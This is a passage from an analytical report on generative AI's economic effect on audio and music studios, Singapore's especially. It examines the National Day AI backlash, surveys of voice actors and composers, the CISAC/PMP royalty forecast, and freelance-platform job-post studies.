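The clearest public objections to AI-made work came around Singapore's National Day, on 9 August. Neo released a song called *Singapore is already 61*, again setting his own lyrics to AI-composed music. Its video included AI-generated politicians, including Prime Minister Lawrence Wong. The studio Edenstone released *Bersama Majulah*, an AI-assisted short film about a pathogen outbreak during a National Day parade. CNA's podcast episode *Will AI replace musicians, artists and filmmakers?* (2026) noted that viewers had called two AI-generated films from that weekend "AI slop".

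A banner at the Kampong Chai Chee housing estate also caused trouble when residents spotted distorted people, malformed hands and flags that didn't look like Singapore's, as Marketing-Interactive reported in *National Day 2026 gave AI a reality check* (2026). The local community club replaced the banner and reminded residents to check AI output carefully before using it, but did not promise to hire an illustrator next time.

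Two senior creatives in Singapore told Marketing-Interactive what they thought was missing. Kelvin Kao, who runs the agency Protocol, saw little craftsmanship and no human story, and thought the work had displaced people without much regard for them. Stanley Yap, head of creative at Splash Productions, cared less about how the work was made than about "whether Singaporeans can see themselves in it", which he thought required humour, shared memories and cultural references that feel instinctively familiar. Both men make a living from this kind of judgement, so they have a reason to stress its value. Neither rejected AI, and Kao's agency treats it as one more tool.

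The wider public seems to have been less bothered. The media monitoring firm CARMA tracked 271 conversations about AI and classed 54 per cent as positive, 37 per cent as neutral and 9 per cent as negative. It also reported that 92.2 per cent of negative conversations mentioned the National Day Parade, which is unsurprising because people were annoyed by National Day adverts. CARMA must have calculated that figure from a different set of posts, because 9 per cent of 271 is 24 or 25 conversations, and no whole number out of 24 or 25 gives 92.2 per cent.

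Consumers seem to care more about an advert's quality than about whether a company used AI. The advertising measurement company DoubleVerify asked people in Singapore how AI-generated adverts would affect their view of a brand. For low-quality adverts, 47 per cent expected a negative effect and 25 per cent a positive one. For adverts that looked professionally produced, 18 per cent expected a negative effect and 45 per cent a positive one. The wording of the question makes this result rather predictable, since few people would prefer a low-quality advert. Sabine Benoit, a marketing professor at Singapore Management University (SMU), commented on CNA's August report, which SMU summarised in *Generative AI ads flood Singapore market*. She thought consumers would seldom mark a company down just for using AI, but that careless or generic work could make them think the company had put little effort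 into its product.

This kind of backlash probably protects illustrators and film crews better than composers. Viewers can point out a six-fingered hand or a wrong flag and post a screenshot of it, but generated music under a voiceover rarely contains an error that an ordinary listener could describe. Of the three works, only Neo's song is reported to use AI music, and people who disliked it were also watching an artificial prime minister, so we can't tell how much the music contributed to their dislike.

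National Day is also a special case, because Singaporeans judge a patriotic film more strictly than a bank's induction video, and much of a studio's ordinary work is closer to the induction video. Clients who saw the uproar may decide to use AI more carefully, and would then need someone with a trained ear to choose and fix what the software produces. A studio could do that job, but so could one of the growing AI agencies.

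### How studios are adapting

Mocha Chai Laboratories, a Singapore post-production company, has used AI for sound since at least the beginning of 2025. Its founder, the film director Chai Yee Wei, told Lui that when a dog won't whine on cue, the company records a person making the noise and uses software to make it sound convincingly like a dog. The company also uses AI to clean up noisy dialogue and to generate the rustle of clothing, which foley artists traditionally perform by hand in time with the picture.

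When an actor can't come back to re-record a line, Mocha Chai can also use AI, with the actor's permission, to re-create the voice and have it speak new dialogue. This saves the producer a delay and the studio a booking. But like a studio whose clients use AI instead, the actor may lose work, and with it a session fee unless the contract provides for one.

Chai's team also uses AI to win jobs. During pitches, it generates pictures of a scene and alters them while the client watches. A music studio could similarly play five generated sketches at the first meeting, then compose a full track based on the one the client likes. This would save the unpaid hours that go into demos for jobs the studio doesn't get. The risk is that a client who learns how quickly the sketch was made may question what the rest of the fee is for.

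These tools are useful only if they save more work than they create. Ervin Han, who runs the Singapore animation studio Robot Playground Media, told Lui that AI had failed if his staff spent longer fixing its output than doing the job themselves would have taken. When he said this, around the end of 2024, his studio used AI mainly in preparation because it was not good enough for cinema animation. Music tools have improved since then, and users can avoid some of the fixing by regenerating a single chorus. But a composer who has to repair a Tamil lyric and rebuild a muddy string part may still find it quicker to start again.

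Studios can also concentrate on work that clients find hard to do with an AI subscription. A director in the booth can tell whether a Malay line sounds like a Singaporean speaking or someone reading a translation, and can get the actor to fix it in seconds. Yap had this sort of familiarity in mind. A studio can also record live musicians, as Zhang did for his film client, and offer clearer rights than a generator that excludes television from its standard licence. This strategy is plausible, but there are no public figures on how many Singapore clients will pay extra for such work. They are least likely to do so for small web films, where the savings from AI are most tempting.

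### What the Australian sound trade reports

Australian studios face similar pressures and describe them in more detail. *Sound+Music in 2026* (2026), released in September by the advertising trade publication Campaign Brief, described a market with more content and more kinds of sound work, but more pressure on budgets and deadlines. Clients want more formats and versions, often for less money. Craig Conway, creative director of Final Sound, complained of pressure to make everything "faster, cheaper and somehow better than the thing we made last Tuesday". Jennifer Taunton, founder of the music supervision company Level Two, agreed that clients were watching costs but thought their expectations had, if anything, gone up.

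Campaign Brief concluded that technology makes competent audio easier to produce and distinctive audio more valuable. Studio owners have good reason to hope so, and a trade report on their best work also helps them promote it. The claim could be true without helping most of them. If one client in ten pays double for distinctive audio and the other nine generate competent audio themselves, the studios' total income falls by 80 per cent even though distinctive audio has become more valuable.

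A year earlier, the studios in Campaign Brief's *Sound+Music Alive in 2025* (2025) had disagreed about how much AI affected them. Brendan Woithe of Klang Studios accepted that companies were selling complete AI soundtracks but did not think these soundtracks affected the kind of jobs that came to a creative studio. Paul Le Couteur, the head of sound at Squeak E. Clean, thought AI tools and tighter budgets were adding to the pressure on mid- and lower-budget jobs. Both could be right, since a studio that mostly handles large campaigns would not see the small jobs disappear. Ang made the same distinction about photography in Singapore.

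The Australians also gave reasons other than AI for lean times. Justin Bodanac of Bang Bang Studios said advertising had shrunk, which he linked to the cost of living, and thought work was picking up again as interest rates fell. Woithe said clients often leave the sound until after the edit and spend its budget on other problems first. Jess Bonney of the music library Audio Network said tighter budgets had created opportunities for its catalogue. So library music was still benefiting from tight budgets in 2025, when AI generators were already available.

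Some studios have found jobs that would hardly exist without AI. For the food delivery company Menulog, Heckler Sound used a performer and an AI clone of that performer to make adverts for hundreds of locations, restaurants and shops. Few clients would have paid for hundreds of separate recording sessions, so most of those versions probably took no work away from anyone. Singapore, with its four official languages, seems well suited to such campaigns, as long as the studio and the performer both get a share of the extra value.

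Level Two, by contrast, did not recommend AI-generated music to clients at all. Marcus Brooke-Smith, its head of supervision, cited the legal risks and argued that there was plenty of good human-made music at every price. This advice suits Level Two, which helps clients find and license existing music, but it is less helpful to composers because a client who follows it may license a catalogue track instead of commissioning new music.

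Studios that use AI to save time may also find it harder to train people. Bodanac compared a junior audio engineer to an apprentice chef who learns by peeling hundreds of potatoes, and said AI was eliminating the equivalent tasks. Lui reported that Simon Chesterman, a law professor in Singapore, asked where senior people would come from if nobody spent hours editing any more. A small studio under pressure may have little choice, because not hiring a junior saves a salary now and leaves it short of experienced engineers only years later.

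### Whether adapting restores a studio's income

A studio that works faster can earn more per hour and still go out of business. The table uses the same imaginary studio as before, which used to do ten jobs a month, each taking 50 hours. All its clients have now cut their budgets by 60 per cent, from S$5,000 a job to S$2,000.

| What the studio does | Hours per job | Jobs a month | Monthly revenue (S$) | Revenue per hour worked (S$) |
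|---|---|---|---|---|
| Works as before | 50 | 10 | 20,000 | 40 |
| Works twice as fast | 25 | 10 | 20,000 | 80 |
| Works twice as fast and fills the spare time | 25 | 20 | 40,000 | 80 |
| Works two and a half times as fast and fills the spare time | 20 | 25 | 50,000 | 100 |

With monthly costs of S$35,000, the studio loses S$15,000 a month if AI doubles its speed but brings in no new clients. To match its old revenue at the new prices, it needs 25 jobs a month instead of ten, even though some clients have stopped calling. It could instead cut costs by giving up a recording room or not replacing an engineer. That might save the company, but its former workers would still have lost their income.

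Demand for more versions could fill some of the spare time. If the bank wants its film in four languages and six lengths, the studio has 24 files to mix and check. Whether this helps depends on what the bank pays for each file, and the Australian studios complain that clients expect more versions for less money.

No published evidence shows that any of these responses has restored a Singapore studio's income. Chai talked to Lui about what AI had made possible and how much time it saved. Conway and Taunton described the Australian market without saying what they earned. The most specific claim of a recovery is the report of Zhang's higher profits in China.

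## Surveys of audio workers and forecasts of lost income

No published survey appears to cover whether Singapore's composers, producers or voice actors have lost work to AI. The closest is a 2026 poll by NTUC, the national trade union federation. Almost 30 per cent of respondents felt anxious that AI would replace their job or current role, according to the healthcare workers' union HSEU. The poll covered workers in general and did not measure lost work.

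In 2022 Singapore's creative industries had about 76,000 workers, of whom 14,000 were freelancers, according to Gan's *Written reply to PQ on Proportion of Workers Hired as Employees*. But Gan added that the government does not track companies' use of freelancers, so official figures would not show it if production companies had halved their bookings of freelance voice actors last year.

Surveys in other countries are more useful, as long as readers distinguish between fearing the loss of work, having lost a job and earning less. Campaigners and reporters often treat these as the same thing.

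### Voice actors who know they have lost a job

In 2026, 21 per cent of voice actors told the National Association of Voice Actors (NAVA), a US body, that they had knowingly lost work to synthetic voices, up six percentage points from 2025, according to KBEW 98 Country's *Nearly 15 percent of Voice Actors Say They Have Lost Jobs*.

NAVA's *The State of Voiceover* (2024) asked, "Have you ever knowingly lost a job to a synthetic voice?" If NAVA has kept the word "ever" in later surveys, the share answering yes should rise each year even if actors lose jobs to AI at a constant rate, because people who lost a job in 2023 still answer yes in 2026. The question also doesn't distinguish an actor who lost one job out of 200 from one who lost a client worth half a year's income.

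The word "knowingly" excludes actors who never heard about the job, but some of the losses actors do report are guesses. NAVA also asked how people found out. Some answers leave little doubt, such as a client saying that a synthetic voice was faster and cheaper. Another answer option was that a client's work had stopped with little or no notice, which could equally mean that the client had run out of money.

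NAVA collected 1,379 responses for *The State of Voiceover* (2026) between 22 January and 22 February 2026, using social media posts, voiceover groups on Facebook and its own contact list of about 4,000 people. Some of the six-point rise may come from a different mix of people answering, although a rise that large would be too big to put down to chance in random samples of this size. The samples weren't random, and NAVA's methods changed a little between the two years. For *The State of Voiceover* (2025), the contact list had about 3,000 names and the survey was open for 17 days instead of 32.

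### What composers fear and what they have signed away

Surveys of composers mostly record their fears about AI. PRS for Music, which collects royalties for British songwriters and composers, published a survey in January 2026 that drew over 2,630 responses from its members. *Four in five creators worried about AI-generated music competing with human-created music* (Harteam Moore, 2026) reports that 79 per cent were worried about competition from AI-generated music, up five percentage points since 2023, and 76 per cent agreed that AI has the potential to harm creators' livelihoods. A fully booked composer could give both answers, and the second is about creators in general.

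In the same month, the Independent Society of Musicians (ISM) and four other British creators' organisations published a joint report. Creative Boom's *Brave New World?* described evidence from more than 10,000 illustrators, writers, musicians, photographers and performers. The findings included disappearing jobs and cancelled commissions. Many creators also wondered whether their careers could last, which is again a view of the future rather than a report of work already lost.

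The Ivors Academy, which represents British songwriters and composers, and the Musicians' Union have asked media composers about their contracts, a subject closer to the Singapore studios' complaint. In an earlier survey for their Fair Score campaign, 41 per cent had given up more of their mechanical rights (the right to be paid when music is copied) than they wanted to, and 64 per cent called the commissioning environment coercive. Millicent Stephenson's *Are you a media composer working in or for the UK?* (2025) reports these results and adds that commissioners now use the threat of generative AI to pressure composers. The arranger Zhang Guangyi described similar bargaining in China. A new Fair Score survey closed in November 2025, but its results do not appear to be public.

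Questions about pay also tend to produce opinions. Queen Mary University of London's *Creative industry workers feel job worth and security under threat from AI* reports that creative workers in Britain believed generative AI was lowering the financial value of their work, partly because employers now asked them to review AI output instead of creating their own. They may be right, but this finding doesn't measure what they were paid. Communicate magazine's *Creative freelancers report rising stress as AI anxiety and budget cuts bite* describes a survey of 152 self-employed creatives, half of whom named client budget cuts as the biggest harm to their work in 2025. That answer would include any clients who cut budgets because AI was cheaper, but it doesn't separate them from clients who had other reasons.

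To measure a fall in income, researchers need the same people's earnings before and after AI tools arrived, or official earnings data for the occupation. Official US data are not alarming so far. One study with figures through 2025 found no fall in artists' earnings and a "more mixed" pattern in employment, according to Winsome Marketing, a marketing company that thought it was too early for the data to settle the matter. Gallup gives music directors and composers a high AI exposure score, about 0.70 compared with 0.18 for actors, because much of their work overlaps with what AI tools can draft or modify. But exposure measures what software could do, not what clients have bought. The occupation also includes choir and orchestra conductors, whose earnings could hide a fall in jingle writers' income.

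### Who answers and who has gone

People who have lost work have more reason to fill in a questionnaire about losing work. Professional bodies add to that incentive when they explain how they will use the answers. *Voice Actors & AI* (2026), a survey form from the Australian voice actors' association AAVA, says the association will use the results to inform the government of the industry's "specific needs and genuine concerns". The ISM put out an open call for responses to a two-minute questionnaire on generative AI and said that the answers would inform its work on AI's effects, according to The Unsigned Guide. A voice actor who has had a good year may not see the point of taking part.

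A modest difference in willingness to answer changes a survey's result a lot. If voice actors who had lost a job to AI were twice as likely as the others to answer NAVA's survey, its figure of 21 per cent would mean that only about 12 per cent of all voice actors had lost one.

Surveys also miss people who have left the trade, which lowers the result. An actor who retrains as a teacher stops reading voiceover groups on Facebook and may let a membership lapse. If, for every 100 people still working, ten had quit after losing work to AI, including them would raise NAVA's figure from 21 to 28 per cent. The size of either adjustment is unknown, so 21 per cent could be too high or too low.

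In the Voiceovers Team's *State of the Industry Report 2025* (2025), a survey of a British voiceover site's subscribers, 58 per cent called the industry unhealthy, 30 per cent were neutral and 12 per cent called it healthy. The Voiceovers Team found the mood more settled than a year earlier and suggested that subscribers had moved from shock to realism. The mood may also have seemed more settled because the most pessimistic subscribers had cancelled.

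AI companies have the opposite interest. Water & Music's *Tools, not tricks* (2026) surveyed 1,525 musicians for Moises, which sells AI music software, and listed the idea that AI is "devastating livelihoods" among the myths it wanted to test. Two thirds of the musicians had used AI. When asked what AI had enabled them to do, 20 per cent chose cutting studio costs. Some of the money saved must otherwise have gone to studios.

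### Interviews with game audio workers

Interviews with workers in the Australian games industry show how people come to use AI when they would rather not, though they can't show how common lost work is. The researcher Sam Whiting conducted them with John Oestmann, George Martin and Susannah Emery, according to ArtsHub's *AI is changing the game for voice actors*. The industry was laying people off and had long relied on "crunch", or unpaid overtime before a deadline. Many workers who preferred not to use AI said they would consider it if time or money ran short. Advertising deadlines and budgets are usually tight too, so a Singapore composer may well consider it for the same reasons.

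Whiting reported in March 2025 that audio workers were generally more pessimistic than other people in the industry. One participant described fear and anxiety about job security. Yet over half the participants said that AI and automation left them more time for creative work, and one wanted software trained on their own music to help them get past writer's block. A composer can welcome a tool that speeds up the work and still worry that clients will buy the same tool.

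Whiting also found that some people interested in AI felt unable to talk about it because colleagues treated the subject as taboo. If composers hide their use of AI from colleagues, they may also underreport it in their union's surveys.

### How the CISAC forecast reaches 24 per cent

The most widely quoted figure for lost income comes from CISAC's *Global economic study shows human creators' future at risk from generative AI* (2024), which forecast that music creators could lose 24 per cent of their revenue by 2028. CISAC, the world federation of the societies that collect royalties for authors and composers, commissioned the figure from the consulting firm PMP Strategy, which explained its method in *Study on the economic impact of Generative AI* (2024).

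The 24 per cent is revenue at risk, a forecaster's estimate of the income that AI output could take from human creators by a given year. It is the difference between PMP's forecasts for 2028 with and without generative AI, not a fall from today's income. PMP expected collecting societies to bring in about €16 billion for music creators in 2028 without AI, and about €4 billion less with it. Societies collected about €11.7 billion in 2023, so if the forecast came true, creators would lose the expected growth but still receive roughly as much in 2028 as in 2023, before adjusting for inflation.

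PMP started by dividing royalties according to where people use the music, and projected each stream to 2028 as if generative AI did not exist. It then assumed that AI music would replace a certain share of each stream:

- 30 per cent of digital royalties, because of AI music in social media videos, streamed programmes, mood playlists and games
- 22 per cent of television and radio royalties, mainly because low-budget programmes would use AI for background music
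- 22 per cent of live and background royalties, because shops, malls and restaurants would play AI music
- 21 per cent of CD and video royalties, which PMP put down to video games

PMP expected AI to have little or no effect on the remaining streams. The total loss is the average of the rates at which AI replaces each stream, weighted by the stream's share of royalties.

The published total can be checked against the €12.59 billion in music royalties that societies collected in 2024. Broadcasting accounted for 27 per cent and performance for 26.7 per cent, according to Complete Music Update (2025). Digital accounted for about 41 per cent, a share worked back from the 2025 figures in *CISAC meldet zum 100. weltweite Rekordeinnahmen bei Tantiemen* (Schlinger, 2026). The table multiplies these shares by PMP's rates, then by rates 50 per cent lower and 50 per cent higher, and gives each loss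 as a percentage of all music royalties.

| Royalty stream | Share of 2024 royalties (%) | Loss at half PMP's rates (%) | Loss at PMP's rates (%) | Loss at 1.5 times PMP's rates (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital | 40.8 | 6.1 | 12.2 | 18.4 |
| Television and radio | 27.0 | 3.0 | 5.9 | 8.9 |
| Live and background | 26.7 | 2.9 | 5.9 | 8.8 |
| CD, video and other | 5.5 | 0.6 | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| Total | 100 | 12.6 | 25.2 | 37.8 |
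| Loss on €16 billion | | €2.0 billion | €4.0 billion | €6.0 billion |

PMP's rates give a total loss of 25.2 per cent, slightly above the published 24. Some gap is expected because the table applies the CD rate to the whole of the last stream, including income that PMP thought AI would barely affect. With no loss in that stream, the total is 24.1 per cent, which is consistent with the published figure.

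The replacement rates are much less certain. PMP interviewed about 50 people from the music and audiovisual industries between July and September 2024, held workshops with CISAC's members and turned their judgements into percentages. It did not observe clients replacing human music at these rates. The method does not rule out a loss half as large or 50% larger. The digital rate affects the total most, with each ten-point change moving it by four points, or about €650 million a year.

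PMP's 22 per cent rate for live and background music looks odd. PMP justified it entirely by AI music in public places such as shops, but the stream also includes concerts, where audiences pay to see people perform. If concerts brought in half of the royalties and lost nothing to AI, royalties from shops and restaurants would have to fall by 44 per cent to produce an average of 22 per cent.

### Related forecasts for Australia, France and Germany

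The rights society APRA AMCOS estimated in *AI and Music* that 23 per cent of music creators' revenue in Australia and New Zealand would be at risk by 2028, with a cumulative loss of AU$519 million. The loss in 2028 alone would be AU$227 million, according to iMusician's *AI could threaten significant amount of musicians' revenue by 2028*. Combined with the 23 per cent estimate, this implies that creators would otherwise earn about AU$987 million that year.

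APRA AMCOS commissioned *AI and Music* (2024) from the consulting firm Goldmedia, which based it on interviews with experts and a survey of music creators. Goldmedia had already made a similar forecast for the French society Sacem and the German society GEMA, putting the loss at 27 per cent by 2028. Of the more than 15,000 people surveyed for that earlier study, 71 per cent feared no longer being able to make a living, according to TRENDS MENA's *Over 70 percent of musicians fear AI, says French-German study*. A survey that large gives a good picture of members' fears, but forecasters can't use it to determine how much music a supermarket chain will generate in 2028.

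The agreement between the forecasts of 23, 24 and 27 per cent adds little to the evidence, because Goldmedia produced two of the three, and rights societies, which want AI companies to pay for the music they train on, commissioned them all. APRA AMCOS, Sacem and GEMA also belong to CISAC, whose members helped PMP to set its rates.

### What royalties have done since

CISAC's members collected a record €15.5 billion in royalties across all the arts in 2025, up 11.3 per cent, according to Schlinger. About 52 per cent of the increase came from one new member, The Mechanical Licensing Collective in the United States, whose income CISAC had not counted before. Without it, growth would have been about 5.4 per cent, down from more than 6 per cent in 2024 and more than 7 per cent in 2023.

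Music royalties are still close to PMP's forecast for a world without AI. That forecast has them growing from €11.7 billion in 2023 to €16 billion in 2028, or about 6.4 per cent a year, which would have put them at €13.3 billion in 2025. Schlinger's figures imply a total of about €14 billion, or €13.2 billion without the new member. APRA AMCOS also announced "record-breaking results" in its *2025-2026 Year in Review* (2026). Growth was slower in Singapore's region, where music royalties rose by 2.9 per cent in 2024, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Global songwriter royalty collections reached $13.6bn in 2024*.

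None of this refutes the forecast, because PMP expected €4 billion of the €10 billion cumulative loss to occur in 2028 alone. Royalties may also fall slowly, because a broadcaster typically pays a society for access to its whole catalogue, and replacing some of the music with AI may not lower the bill until the two sides renegotiate.

Television and radio royalties fell by about 3 per cent in 2025. They are the royalties closest to television advertising, but they would also fall if viewers and advertisers moved online, and digital royalties rose sharply that year even after allowing for the new member. Live and background royalties grew by 7.7 per cent, with no sign yet that AI music in shops was reducing the total.

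### Why studio fees are missing

PMP counted only the royalties that societies collect for music creators, leaving out the upfront payments that make up most of a commercial studio's income. For film and television authors, however, it included part of the production budget. PMP expected composers for screen and games to receive fewer commissions, but did not estimate how much they would lose in fees.

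In the earlier example of the bank's web film, generated music cuts the audio budget by S$5,900. The bank would have paid all of that directly, so none of the loss would appear in CISAC's figures. A television advert might also earn the composer royalties, which PMP's forecast would cover, but it would cover nothing for a composer who had accepted a buyout (a single fee with no later royalties). The forecast also leaves out voice actors, because PMP treated voice cloning as mainly a matter of performers' rights.

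PMP's estimates for business music are more pessimistic and closer to the work the studios do. PMP expected that by 2028 AI would account for 57 per cent of the market for music in audiovisual productions, social media, public places and brands' own content, and around 60 per cent of music libraries' revenue. These are estimates of AI's market share, not of composers' losses. If AI mostly displaces library music, the libraries will lose income before the studios do.

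The royalty forecast has nonetheless been repeated as a claim about composers' whole income. Roberto Neri, chief executive of the Ivors Academy, said songwriters and media composers faced "losing nearly a quarter of their income by 2028", according to Complete Music Update's *AI-generated music will suck €4 billion a year away from music creators*. Their income would fall that much only if fees fell as fast as royalties. If royalties fell by 24 per cent, a composer who earns S$80,000 a year in fees and S$20,000 in royalties would lose S$4,800, less than 5 per cent of the total. If fees also fell by 60 per cent, the steepest cut in project budgets that studios described to CNA, the composer would lose another S$48,000.

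## What hiring platforms and music services record

Online freelance marketplaces record every job clients post, and streaming services log every upload and play. Unlike survey results, these records don't depend on who chooses to respond. But each company can record only the activity on its own platform. If an agency in Singapore phones a studio about music for a bank's film, the job doesn't appear on Upwork, a large American freelance marketplace.

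### Separating AI from a weak market

Ovcharenko (2026), in *The Upwork market in Q2 2026*, counted 448,118 job posts on Upwork between April and June, 14.2 per cent fewer than in the previous quarter. Posts fell in all twelve categories of work. Ovcharenko, whose company GigRadar sells software for bidding on Upwork jobs, thought the geographic pattern fitted a weak economy better than AI, because posts from France fell by 31 per cent while posts from Pakistan rose by 6 per cent. A 14 per cent fall in audio jobs that quarter would not be evidence that AI had reduced demand for composers, because it would match the fall across the whole platform.

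Economists deal with this problem by using difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group exposed to AI with the change in a similar unexposed group. Suppose a platform carried 100 writing jobs a month before ChatGPT came out and 70 a month afterwards, while jobs that ChatGPT can't do fell from 100 to 90. Judging by the second group, writing would have lost 10 jobs a month anyway, so the estimated effect of AI is a fall of 20, or 22 per cent of the 90 that the platform would otherwise have carried.

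The estimate is right only if writing jobs would have fallen to 90 without AI. Nobody can observe that, so researchers check whether the two groups rose and fell together before ChatGPT. The comparison jobs must also be unaffected by AI. If AI had eliminated five of them, they would otherwise have fallen only to 95, and the true effect on writing would be 25 jobs rather than 20. The estimate would also be wrong if something else reduced writing jobs more than the comparison jobs over the same period, such as a slump among the technology companies that order blog posts.

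### Writing and image jobs after ChatGPT

In *Who is AI replacing?*, Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025) applied this method to a large, unnamed global platform. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release in November 2022, posts for writing and coding jobs had fallen by 21 per cent relative to jobs that need more manual skill. Posts for image creation fell by 17 per cent after image generators appeared.

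*Who Is AI Replacing?*, an earlier working paper by Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2024), gives enough detail to repeat its main calculation. It starts with 1.39 million posts from July 2021 to July 2023, which an algorithm grouped by the skills that clients tended to request together. It leaves out social media marketing and some other job types because their numbers had not moved in step with the comparison group's before ChatGPT was released.

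The table uses their averages for weekly posts per country, which are in logarithms so that large and small markets count equally. The comparison group was data entry, audio and video, and its average change was −0.13. If d is an exposed group's change minus that average, the estimated effect is e^d − 1.

| Type of job | Before ChatGPT | After ChatGPT | Change | Change beyond comparison group (d) | Estimated effect |
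|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data entry | 2.08 | 1.84 | −0.24 | | |
| Audio services | 0.63 | 0.56 | −0.07 | | |
| Video services | 1.26 | 1.19 | −0.07 | | |
| Writing | 2.23 | 1.74 | −0.49 | −0.36 | −30% |
| Software, apps and websites | 3.59 | 3.23 | −0.36 | −0.23 | −21% |
| Engineering | 1.10 | 0.86 | −0.24 | −0.11 | −11% |

These results are within half a percentage point of the published ones. Demirci and colleagues also found that posts fell further in the types of work that people googled together with "ChatGPT". This pattern strengthens the case that AI caused the fall, because a general slump would not obviously produce it.

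Hui, Reshef and Zhou followed freelancers instead of posts in a second well-known study, which they summarised in Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*. After new AI software came out in 2022, freelancers in exposed occupations lost 2 per cent of their contracts and 5 per cent of their earnings compared with freelancers in less exposed ones. Experienced freelancers with long records of good work did especially badly. These losses are smaller than the 21 per cent fall in posts, but the two studies measured different things. A freelancer who loses writing jobs can bid for other work, and one who gives up altogether may drop out of the figures.

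Image work is probably the closest of these trades to music, because clients buy a finished creative product in both, but the evidence on it is less consistent. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) cites Hui and colleagues' finding that image generators significantly reduced artists' employment and earnings. *AI-Driven Transformation of Digital Platform Work* (2026) cites a 2023 Upwork study that found no effect on image work. However, that study tested ChatGPT's effect, and ChatGPT at first produced only text, so the two findings may not conflict.

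### Why these studies miss music

Demirci and colleagues classed audio production and sound design as manual work and used them as part of a comparison group for jobs exposed to AI, which was reasonable in 2023. Audio job posts fell by about 7 per cent after ChatGPT's release, while data entry posts fell by 21 per cent, so The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that audio and video editing had felt little impact. But the data end more than a year before clients in China began quoting AI prices to the arranger Zhang Guangyi. The audio sample is also small, at roughly 12,000 posts worldwide over two years, or about 1 per cent of the total.

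Repeating the study now with the same comparison group could give the wrong answer for writing too. If music generators have reduced the number of audio posts, the number of posts in the comparison group will have fallen further, and AI's effect on writers will look smaller than it is.

Many researchers rate a job's exposure to AI by how much of the work a language model could do. A 2026 study of freelancers, described in the UCLA Anderson Review, scored audio and music production 0.0 on a scale from 0 to 1. Gallup, by contrast, rated composers as highly exposed. Zero is a fair score for language models, since a chatbot can't deliver a mixed recording, but it doesn't cover music generators such as Suno.

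### Newer figures that include audio

*The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026), by Chin, Kala and colleagues at OpenAI and Upwork, compared each Upwork category's share of all posts in the first half of 2025 with its share a year later. Two categories cover a studio's work: audio and music production, and performing arts, which includes voice talent. Neither was among the 15 largest gains or the 15 largest losses.

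The smallest gain on those lists was 0.04 percentage points and the smallest loss was 0.09, so no audio category can have gained or lost more than that. Even a loss that small could matter to a small category. If audio production had 1 per cent of posts, it lost at most 9 per cent of its share, but if it had only 0.3 per cent, it could have lost 30 per cent without making the list. By comparison, content writing, one of the categories most clearly hurt, lost 31 per cent of its share, falling 0.57 points to 1.27 per cent.

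A category can also lose jobs while keeping its share of the market. Ovcharenko counted 27 per cent fewer posts on Upwork in the second quarter of 2026 than three quarters earlier, so audio jobs would have fallen by 27 per cent even if their share had not changed.

Chin and colleagues also checked whether the activities people use ChatGPT for most lost share on Upwork between 2023 and 2025. Of 63 categories, 43 fit this pattern, with either heavier ChatGPT use and a loss of share or lighter use and a gain. This test misses clients who replace a composer with Suno, as the exposure scores do, because those clients' use of Suno does not appear in ChatGPT's records. Chin and colleagues present their results as descriptive and do not claim that AI caused the changes.

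Ovcharenko instead sorted jobs by what the client receives. Posts for work that needs a live human, such as phone sales, fell by 1.6 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, while posts for work delivered as a file fell by 19.9 per cent. Jingles and recorded voiceovers are delivered as files, but Ovcharenko did not publish a figure for audio, and the steepest falls on his list were in visual work such as presentation design.

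Not every platform reports a decline. *Humans Strike Back* (2025), from the rival marketplace Freelancer, reported soaring demand for designers and video creators in the second quarter of 2025 and credited AI with making human creativity more valuable. The company has an obvious interest in that conclusion, and its index counts jobs without a comparison group.

### What happened to pay

According to The Decoder, Demirci and colleagues' study found that clients' average budget for the exposed jobs that remained rose by 5.71 per cent, and the number of skills they asked for rose by 2.18 per cent. The higher average need not contradict the Singapore studios' reports of shrinking budgets, because an average can rise without anyone paying more. If one client pays US$50 for a simple job and another pays US$150 for a harder one, the average is US$100. When the first client switches to AI, the average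 becomes US$150, but the freelancer doing the harder job earns no more than before.

Ovcharenko's prices also suggest that jobs are disappearing rather than getting cheaper. Posts for fixed-price jobs under US$500 fell by 12.9 per cent in one quarter, while the median budget barely moved, from US$74.90 to US$74.62. Clients advertise these budgets before anyone bids, so the figures would not capture the haggling that Zhang described.

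The evidence on larger jobs is mixed. Creatives Unite's *The more commodified your job, the more likely AI can do it* cites Upwork's report that contracts worth more than US$1,000 had increased. Ovcharenko found that fixed-price posts above US$5,000 fell by 18.8 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, more than any other price band. Both could be true, because the thresholds differ and an advertised job is not yet a contract.

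Chin and colleagues found that job posts asking for AI skills or tools, or for someone to improve AI output, had fixed budgets about 52 per cent higher than other posts in the same category and month. Hourly rates were only about 1.5 per cent higher, but freelancers hired by the hour worked 41 per cent more hours. These clients therefore seem to be ordering bigger jobs rather than paying more for the same work. A studio could sell repairs to AI-generated tracks, but it would need enough hours of repair work to replace the composing it had lost.

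### How far short online jobs resemble a studio's work

A US$75 freelance job has little in common with a bank project that has a S$10,000 audio budget. The freelancer usually delivers one file to a stranger. A studio manages the whole project and may have worked with the same agency for years.

AI's effect also seems to depend on the size of the job. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* cites research by Teutloff and colleagues, who found that demand fell most for short-term jobs that AI could do, such as writing and translation. If that pattern holds for audio, platform figures would exaggerate the threat to a national television campaign but might be a fair guide to a 15-second social media clip. However, the figures could instead understate the threat to larger jobs, because an agency has junior staff who can spend an afternoon generating music, whereas a café owner may find it easier to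 pay someone US$75.

Job posts don't measure sales either, since clients on the platform Demirci and colleagues studied awarded as few as a quarter of the jobs they posted. *AI and Jobs* (2023) reports that completed jobs fell in markets where ChatGPT mainly displaced freelancers and rose where it mainly made them more productive. Audio might contain both kinds of market, with less work for composers of background music and more for engineers who clean up sound for a growing number of videos.

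Company spending records are closer to client invoices, which could show why studios lost work. According to Mediabistro, a February 2026 study by Ramp, a US corporate card provider, found that more than half of the businesses that spent money on freelance platforms in 2022 had stopped by 2025. Freelance marketplaces' share of company spending fell from 0.66 to 0.14 per cent, while the share spent on AI models rose from zero to 2.85 per cent.

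For a company that spends US$1 million, that means US$5,200 less for freelance platforms and US$28,500 more for AI. Most of the AI money must therefore have come from somewhere else or paid for things the company didn't buy before. Some businesses may also have kept their freelancers but paid them directly to avoid the platform's fees.

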